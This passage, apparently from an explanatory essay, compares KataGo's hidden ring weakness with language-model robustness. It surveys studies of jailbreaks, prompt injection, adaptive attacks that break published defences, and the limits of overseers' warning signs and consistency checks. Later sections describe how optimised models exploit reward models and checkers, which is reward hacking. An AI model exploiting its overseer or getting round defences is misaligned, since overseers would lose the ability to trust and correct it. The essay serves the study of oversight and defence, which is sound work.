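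Howe and colleagues also compared the costs for each side. The attack compute $A$ needed to keep the success rate at 2% rose with the defender's training compute $D$ roughly as

$$A=k\,D^{s},\qquad s<1$$

If $s$ were 0.5, for example, a defender who used four times as much compute would force the attacker to use only twice as much. The attacker had this advantage at every model size tested. But $k$ increased with size, so attacking very large, well-trained models might eventually take more compute than defending them. Nobody has shown that the trend continues that far, and the models tested were mostly classifiers, not models that write long answers or carry out tasks.

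### More time to reason

Modern language models can also spend more computation on each answer by reasoning at greater length. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of how this affects their resistance to attack, using OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini. In one group of tasks, the models solved arithmetic problems while an attacker controlled a passage they had been told to ignore. The attacker tried to make them give a particular wrong answer, such as 42. This closely parallels the ring attack, because the models could do the arithmetic and the correct answer was not in doubt.

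The success rate of an attack of fixed strength on these tasks tended towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. It sometimes rose first, apparently because a model needs some reasoning to follow the attacker's pattern. Longer reasoning also stopped most attacks that planted instructions in web pages. The models had not been trained against these particular attacks.

Reasoning helped much less when the attacker could reword a request for harmful information. An automated attacker usually succeeded within a few attempts, no matter how much the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this largely to ambiguity, since a harmless version of the question may deserve an answer even if the answer could also help someone do harm.

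They also had 40 people try to make o1-preview break its rules, without telling them how much reasoning the model was using. The testers collected 20 successful prompts at each reasoning level, and the researchers tried each prompt at the other levels.

| Level of reasoning | 1 (least) | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (most) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
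| Prompts from other levels that worked | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

More reasoning roughly doubled the work of finding a successful prompt, but people still succeeded after about 23 attempts on average.

*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results in 12 open models. Raising QwQ-32B's reasoning budget from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of planted instructions it ignored from about 35% to 75%. Resistance to harmful requests barely changed.

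Longer reasoning can also create a new risk if an attacker can see it. If each token has at least a chance $p$ of revealing something it shouldn't, the chance that this happens somewhere in $L$ tokens is at least

$$1-(1-p)^L$$

If $p$ is one in 10,000, this is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In one model, the share of cases where the reasoning stayed free of planted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20% over that range. How much this matters depends on whether the attacker can benefit from the reasoning itself or needs to change the final answer.

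*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) reports that extra computation for reasoning helps most when models are already fairly robust, and suggests this is because they can apply familiar rules to attacks that resemble their training data. The Go results are loosely consistent with this, since deeper search nearly stopped two new ring attacks on the adversarially trained program but not the original attack on the undefended one. However, the two programs faced different attackers.

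### Attackers who adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks, in which a user gets a model to break its rules, and prompt injections, in which someone else plants instructions in the material the model reads. Developers often test a defence with a fixed collection of known attacks, but this study let the attacker adapt to each defence and gave it plenty of computing power. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero.

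Two of the defences tried to keep a model focused on its user's request by marking or repeating trusted text. Known attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, while an automated search for new attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time. Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with over 500 participants, who found 265 successful attacks on one of these defences and 178 on the other. Participants found a working attack in every contest scenario, while the fixed attack used for comparison never worked.

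Testing a system against a fixed set of attacks, like testing a Go program against ordinary players, gives little information about how it would perform against an opponent trained to beat it. In both fields, a defence looked almost perfect until someone trained an attacker against it.

The parallel is limited. Nasr and colleagues wanted to know whether the defences could be broken, not how much computation it took, so their results can't be compared with the computation needed to attack KataGo. They also tested each defence alone. Companies may combine several, including separate models that check inputs and outputs, and a combination could be harder to break than any single defence.

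### Hidden gaps and known weaknesses in language models

Some of these failures belong to areas that developers already know are weak, while others would be invisible in the usual tests.

| Failure | What the usual tests show | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Following instructions planted in a web page | developers test for it directly | known weak area |
| Answering a harmful request after rewording | success is common, but people disagree about which answers are wrong | known weak area, partly due to unclear rules |
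| Misclassifying when attack text moves to the start | near-perfect resistance if tests copy the training | hidden gap |
| Obeying prompts adapted to a particular defence | near-zero success with known attacks | hidden gap within a known weak area |

The last row most closely matches KataGo after 2022, when its developers knew about rings in general but not about each new arrangement. Developers of language models likewise know that their models are vulnerable to planted instructions, but they may not know which instructions will defeat the latest defence.

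All of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how many of the gaps newer models have closed. A frontier model from 2026 may resist every prompt that worked on the o1 models, but that alone wouldn't show that the gaps are closed, because KataGo's retrained networks also beat the original adversary and then lost many games to updated adversaries. To show that a model has closed a gap, testers would need to run new attacks on it, using an attacker that can adapt to it.

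### How much the Go case adds

For judging today's language models, direct evidence from attacks on them matters more than the analogy with Go, because it covers the attacks people actually use. The Go result is still useful because the failure has fewer alternative explanations. A language model that fails may have lacked ability or faced an unclear rule, whereas KataGo was far stronger than its attacker and had a clear goal, which was to win.

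An example with invented numbers shows how much the Go results might change a reasonable person's view. Suppose direct evidence has made someone 90% confident that a current model has gaps an adaptive attacker can find. If they think the Go results are twice as likely if high ability leaves such gaps as if it removes them, their confidence should rise to about 95%. There is no direct evidence yet for a future system well above human level at most tasks. If they started at 50% for that system, they should move to about 67%.

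The factor of two is a guess, and the differences in training and in the attacker's control are reasons to keep it small. The Go results also can't show where another system's gaps are or how often ordinary use would expose them. They are most useful as evidence about systems that far outperform people, because KataGo is one of the few such systems that researchers have attacked this thoroughly.

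## What an overseer can know about where a strong system fails

The human-robust standard relies on an observer who knows exactly when to hand control to a person. Someone who oversees a real system has no such observer. When they disagree with the system's decision, they have to choose whether to defer to it or overrule it.

Suppose an overseer and a program disagree in 10,000 cases, and the program is right in 9,990 of them and the overseer in the other 10. Always deferring to the program is a better policy than always overruling it, because it leads to 10 errors instead of 9,990. But an overseer who knew which 10 cases to overrule would make no errors.

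A warning sign could help to find those 10 cases, but it would have to be extremely selective. Let $h$ be the share of the program's errors that set off the sign, and $f$ the share of its correct decisions that do. Overruling the program at every alarm fixes $10h$ errors and causes $9{,}990f$ new ones, so it helps only if

$$\frac{h}{f}>999$$

Suppose a system makes 10 errors in 10,000 cases, and a warning sign appears in all 10 of those cases and in 1% of the others. An overseer who overruled the system whenever the sign appeared would correct the 10 errors but introduce about 100 new ones, so ignoring the sign would be better. Overruling reduces the number of errors only if the sign is more than about 1,000 times as likely to appear when the system is wrong as when it is right. If missing an error is 100 times as bad as overruling needlessly, that ratio only has to exceed about 10. A sign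 can also be useful if it prompts a closer look, because the overseer then has about 110 cases to examine instead of 10,000.

### What the usual warning signs would have shown

In early 2022, the most obvious evidence for deciding when to trust KataGo was its record. Amateurs and professionals had used it since 2019 to practise and analyse their games, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited either of its weaknesses before they did. The record was good evidence about ordinary games, in which dangerous rings of stones rarely appear. But it was weaker than it looked, because people who check their judgement against a program tend to treat its evaluation as correct. If KataGo evaluated a doomed ring as safe, a player reviewing the game might well have concluded that they had misjudged it themselves.

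KataGo's confidence would have misled an overseer. If the overseer had called in a human whenever KataGo's estimated chance of winning fell below 90%, the call would have come only about a move before the capture in a typical loss to the cyclic adversary, when the ring was already lost. The adversary's more cautious estimates might have given an earlier warning, but anyone who had trained the adversary would already have known about the weakness.

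Deeper search would have been more useful. It corrected most of KataGo's mistakes in one set of test positions, and an overseer who compared a quick search with a long one would have noticed that the results differed. But in the hardest positions, KataGo still chose losing moves after a billion visits, and the overseer might have taken the match between the two searches as strong evidence that the moves were sound.

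A second program's opinion is useful only if that program makes different mistakes from the first. If each program misjudges one position in 1,000 and their errors are independent, both will misjudge the same position once in a million. But if the second program shares 90% of the first one's errors, both will misjudge nine positions in 10,000, and the second will catch only a tenth of the first one's errors. The other leading Go programs also misjudge rings, so their agreement with KataGo about a ring would have been weak evidence that it was right.

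Testing Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo against the adversary could also have misled an overseer. The adversary won so few games against them that the overseer could easily have concluded that both programs evaluated rings of stones correctly.

### What 10,000 games without a failure can prove

Testers can put an upper limit on a failure rate even if they never see a failure. If each trial independently fails with probability $p$, the chance of $N$ trials without a failure is $(1-p)^N$. The 95% limit is the value of $p$ that would make such a clean run only 5% likely:

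$$(1-p)^N=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/N}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{N}\approx\frac{3}{N}$$

If KataGo played 10,000 games against a random sample of strong amateurs who don't know the cyclic attack, and won them all, we could be 95% confident that its chance of losing such a game was at most about 0.03%. That would be compatible with the 2022 network losing 97% of its games against the cyclic adversary, because the 0.03% limit applies only to opponents like those sampled.

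If 1% of KataGo's future games were against that adversary, its overall loss rate would rise to about 1%, more than 30 times the limit. More games against the same kind of amateur would tighten the limit but wouldn't account for this change in opponents.

After Wang and colleagues patched KataGo's passing, their first adversary lost every test game. A thousand straight losses would put its chance of winning below about 0.3%. Their next adversary won all 1,048 games against the same patched program playing without search.

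The tester also has to recognise a failure. Wu estimates that fewer than one dangerous ring appears per thousand games, so the 57 million games used to train the 2022 network could have included tens of thousands. But in every self-play game one copy of KataGo has to lose, so a loss doesn't show that either copy misjudged a ring.

Testing each kind of situation separately is much more efficient. A program that judged 300 randomly chosen ring positions correctly would have an error rate of at most about 1% on positions of that kind. A program with the 2022 network's weakness would fail such a test almost at once. But someone first has to think of testing rings, and then choose a sample that represents their many arrangements.

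### Errors that people can see

An overseer who can't predict a program's errors may still recognise one when it happens. A novice who knows the rules can follow a ring of stones round the board, count its liberties and see that it is in danger. That count is valid even though KataGo is a far stronger player. Human judgement is therefore still useful even when the program is right in 99.9% of disagreements, provided people use it selectively.

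Suppose 12 of the 10,000 disagreements depend on a fact that the overseer can check step by step, and the overseer is right in nine of them. If the overseer always defers to the program, 10 errors remain. If the overseer overrules the program in those 12 cases and defers in the rest, four errors remain: three needless overrides and one mistake by the program in a case where the overseer deferred.

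An overseer can catch the error only if they examine the right part of the board in time and trust their own count over the program's 99% confidence. Tseng and colleagues estimate that amateurs would defend against these attacks virtually every time, but this assumes someone has told them when to take over. An amateur watching a whole game would probably catch fewer errors, because nothing in KataGo's output would draw attention to the ring.

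The error must also be simple enough for people to check. If KataGo rates one opening move half a point better than another, no person can reliably tell whether the rating is right. A systematic error in those ratings could make KataGo lose games even though each move looked reasonable. Overseers would have no grounds to overrule KataGo, and they might not understand the error even if another program exposed it.

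The ring attacks may make a program's errors seem easier for people to recognise than they are. If people mostly discover the weaknesses they can understand, we can't tell from these examples how common the weaknesses they can't understand are.

### Training an adversary as an audit

A program trained to beat KataGo found the ring weakness, which three years of public use had not revealed. Wang and colleagues suggest that such attacks could become an important tool for uncovering hidden weaknesses. An adversary also produces complete games, which people can study to learn what went wrong and the developer can add to the program's training data.

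The successful ring attacks on KataGo and its adversarially trained versions took between 5% and 26% of the victim's training compute. If the same proportions held for a system that cost $1 billion to train, auditing it this way would cost between $50 million and $260 million. There is no evidence that they would hold, since the compute an attack needs depends on the system and on how well hidden the weakness is.

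The auditor also needs a fixed copy of the system and the ability to query it as often as necessary, both of which a developer can easily provide. An outside auditor with a limited number of queries to a closed system can't run the same procedure, but could look for a weakness in a similar open system and then check whether the closed one shares it, as Go players did with FineArt.

An auditing program also needs a way to tell whether it has succeeded. In Go, the final score shows who won. If the system under audit gives business advice or designs experiments, the program may have nothing comparable to train on. Using another AI system as the judge introduces that system's weaknesses into the audit.

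An audit that finds no weakness proves little, because the adversary may have got stuck in training, as some did during the nine rounds of attack and defence. An auditor can reduce this risk by running several searches from different starting points, as Tseng and colleagues did when they found the gift attack. If these searches also fail, the auditor can report only that the methods and amount of computation used did not reveal a weakness.

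### Checking consistency without the right answer

Testers can sometimes prove that a system has made an error without knowing the right answer. If a forecaster gives Argentina a 50% chance of winning the World Cup and a 40% chance of getting through the group stage, at least one forecast must be wrong, because a team has to get through the group stage to win. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) develops this idea into a general method.

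They look for a relation $P$ between inputs that guarantees a relation $Q$ between the correct answers. A system $f$ is consistent if, for all inputs,

$$P(x_1,x_2,\ldots)\ \Rightarrow\ Q\big(f(x_1),f(x_2),\ldots\big)$$

One violation of a consistency check proves that at least one of the system's answers is wrong, but not which one. The team's LessWrong post, *Evaluating superhuman models with consistency checks*, explains why this could help in testing systems that know more than their testers. Most existing tests need human answers, a formal check of correctness, or comparisons between systems, such as Elo ratings.

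Fluri and colleagues tested Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program stronger than any human, with the program searching 400 positions per move. The program scores positions from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). They used 200,000 random positions without pawns for the first check in the table and 400,000 positions from a database of games for each of the others.

| Change to the position | Why the evaluation should stay the same | Differs by over 0.1 | Differs by over 0.5 |
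|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect the board | without pawns or castling, direction doesn't matter | 6.1% | 0.09% |
| Play the program's recommended move | the evaluation already assumes best play | 2.6% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | the player has no choice | 0.4% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two sides | the players' situations are simply exchanged | 0.07% | below 0.01% |

Large inconsistencies were rare but could decide a game. In one position from a master-level game, Leela estimated Black's chance of winning at 68% and recommended a rook move. After that move, its estimate fell to zero because the move let White force checkmate.

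More search reduced the number of failures slowly. Eight times as much search cut the number by a factor of 3 to 6.6. The relationship was close to a power law, and if it continued, reducing failures a hundredfold would take about 160 to 6,000 times as much search.

Looking for failures deliberately turned up large inconsistencies more often than random sampling did. At 1,600 search positions a move, 0.01% of random boards produced a difference above 0.75. An algorithm that repeatedly altered boards to increase the inconsistency produced such differences in 0.08% to 0.2% of cases over three runs. It found fewer small inconsistencies than random sampling did, so how consistent the program appears depends on the method used.

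These checks might well have missed KataGo's weakness. If the program misjudges a ring, it will probably make the same mistake when someone rotates the board, so comparing the two results wouldn't reveal the error. Playing out KataGo's recommended moves would have exposed a contradiction when its estimate dropped sharply, but usually only just before the capture, and only in a game that already contained a ring.

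Wang and colleagues used pairs of boards to isolate the effect of the loop. These pairs amount to a consistency check that KataGo fails, but the researchers designed the check after they had learned from the adversary that loops mattered.

Fluri and colleagues also tested language models from 2023, which were much less consistent than the chess program. GPT-4's probabilities for an event and its opposite should add up to 100%, but in 10.9% of pairs the total was off by more than 20 percentage points. For 78 of 1,560 suspects in a test on bail decisions, GPT-3.5-turbo refused bail but would have granted it if the suspect's criminal record had been worse.

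Instructions that made GPT-4 consider both versions of a question reduced the first kind of failure from 10.9% to 2.9%, but the share of questions on which rewording changed its forecast by more than 20 points rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Fluri and colleagues treat this as a small piece of evidence that passing one check need not make a model more consistent in general.

The main successor to this work, *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025), measures the inconsistency of forecasts by the profit that someone could guarantee by betting against them. A workshop version gives the example of a forecaster who assigned each main party a 60% chance of winning the 2024 US presidential election. Someone who sold the forecaster a bet on each party, priced at 60 cents and paying $1 if that party won, would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1.

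Paleka and colleagues' measure is stricter because its prices move against the bettor as the bettor trades. It counts a guaranteed profit of at least one cent as a failure, a threshold that two 55% forecasts would just reach. Software generates the questions, applies the checks and calculates the profit, so testers can run many more checks than they could write by hand.

They have also released a set of questions whose answers will be known in 2028, when researchers will be able to compare a model's consistency with its accuracy. A good consistency score doesn't show that a model's forecasts are useful, because a model could pass the check on opposites by answering "50%" to every yes-or-no question. Fluri and colleagues likewise warn that a system may still have errors even if no inconsistencies are found.

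### When the overseer is an AI system

If people can't check a system's work fast enough, another AI system can check it for them. A common example is a reward model. People compare pairs of answers from a language model, and the reward model learns to predict which answer they will prefer. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* briefly raises a problem with this arrangement, and *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from FAR.AI, explains it in detail. The language model can earn a high score with good answers or with answers that the reward model wrongly rates as good, and training reinforces both. The reward model is therefore in KataGo's position, facing an opponent that learns from every success against it. This can happen even if nobody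 intends an attack and the language model has not learned that the reward model exists.

The essay gives rough, openly subjective ratings of how likely a main system is to exploit the AI system that helps train or check it.

| Role of the helper | Main system's ability to exploit it | Incentive | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model that scores the main system's work | medium | high | high |
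| AI-assisted human oversight, such as debates between models | medium | high | high |
| Source of examples to imitate | medium | low | low to medium |
| Imitating model that answers harder questions by consulting copies of itself | high | low | medium |
| Tool that inspects the finished system | low | medium | low to medium |

Even a tool that only inspects finished systems can become less reliable with repeated use. If an expensive system fails a check, its developers will probably adjust the training and try again rather than abandon it, and every retry gives the system another chance to pass for the wrong reason. The essay compares this to how a member of the Go team learned to beat Leela Zero after a few games of trial and error.

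An overseer that keeps learning has a better chance, because people can correct it when the main system starts to exploit it. This works if they notice quickly enough and aren't fooled themselves. The essay mentions a well-known case in which a training process learned to appear to grasp an object without doing so, and this fooled the people judging it.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how much harm this kind of exploitation does. Because human judgements are expensive, they treated the judgements of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as correct. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its choices between pairs of answers. Then they optimised a language model against each smaller model's scores and tracked how the large model scored the results.

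At first, both scores rose. With further optimisation, the small model's score kept rising while the large model's score fell. In one set of experiments, the language model wrote $n$ answers and the small model picked the best. The large model's score followed

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\log n-\frac{n-1}{n}}$$

Here $d$ measures how far the selected answers depart from the language model's usual ones, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the small reward model. The true gain is highest at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. With invented values of $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, it peaks at 1.25, when the small model chooses from about 1,400 answers, and choosing from more lowers it. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula from tests with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

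Random error in the scores can't easily explain the decline. Suppose a score is the true quality plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable. Picking high-scoring answers then still raises true quality, though only by half as much as it raises the scores. Gao and colleagues conclude that either the noise didn't fit these assumptions or something else was wrong with the scores. Systematic blind spots are one possibility, though they didn't test for them.

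Larger reward models and more training data reduced the problem. The main system's ability mattered less. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its best true score at almost the same distance from its starting point as one with 1.2 billion, and exploited the reward model about equally. This counts against the idea that a more capable system necessarily exploits its overseer faster, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, both small by current standards. Their method also can't detect blind spots that the large reward model shares with the small ones.

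A theoretical result from September 2026 suggests that more data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, treat the quality of each possible answer as an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. If the developer has $M$ comparisons between answers and lets the trained model depart from the original by at most $K$ (the square of Gao and colleagues' $d$), the average gain in quality satisfies

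$$\text{gain}\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $p$ is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given prompt. The limit applies however the developer uses the comparisons, because answers that never appeared in them can't be chosen on merit. The safe amount of optimisation therefore grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data. If every answer were relevant to every prompt, increasing $M$ from 1,000 to a million would raise the limit that the data places on the gain by only 38%.

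Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship using up to 300,000 comparisons, with a 70-billion-parameter model as the source of correct answers. The relationship explained between 97% and 99% of the variation in their results. That supports the general shape of the curve, though real answers aren't independent draws, and a reward model that learns a general rule can judge answers it has never seen. Whether it judges them correctly depends on the rule, and KataGo's problem with rings also came from the rule it had learned.

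One remedy, proposed in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), is to train adversarial agents to look for weaknesses in the overseer, in this case a reward model. People then review what the agents find and add it to the training data. The paper warned that this could require more human feedback than developers can afford.

*ARES* (2026) describes a more automated version. The method searches for prompts that lead a language model to give a harmful answer that its reward model fails to penalise. It repairs the reward model first, then uses it to retrain the language model. In the experiments, this made the language model considerably safer without reducing its general ability. But a third model decides which answers count as failures, so the method can miss failures that this model does not recognise.

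### When there is no adversary

Most oversight doesn't involve an opponent who is looking for mistakes. Hospital patients don't arrange their scans to fool the program that reads them, and almost nobody who used KataGo to study their own games in 2021 was harmed by its weakness with rings. In such settings, failures from a hidden gap may stay as rare as they were in testing, and the overseer in the opening example can reasonably defer to the system and accept 10 errors in 10,000.

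This objection is correct for many uses, as long as conditions stay the same. A new scanner or a different group of patients could make a rare kind of case common without anyone intending harm. The 10 errors also have to be tolerable, and a low average isn't enough if one of them could destroy a power station.

Selection can have a similar effect to an adversary. Suppose a company asks an AI system for thousands of plans and carries out the one that another program rates highest. The top plan may be excellent, or the program may have badly overrated it, and a serious overestimate becomes more likely as the number of plans grows. Gao and colleagues found that true quality fell in this way even without training the language model against the scores.

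The danger depends on how strong the selection is. With the invented values used above, choosing the best of four answers gives a true gain of about 0.67, and choosing from more answers would still improve the result. A reward model that helps a person choose between a few drafts is therefore probably safe even if it has serious blind spots. The same model is much more likely to fail if it scores millions of attempts during training, because training then gives the system many chances to find those blind spots and rewards it for finding them.
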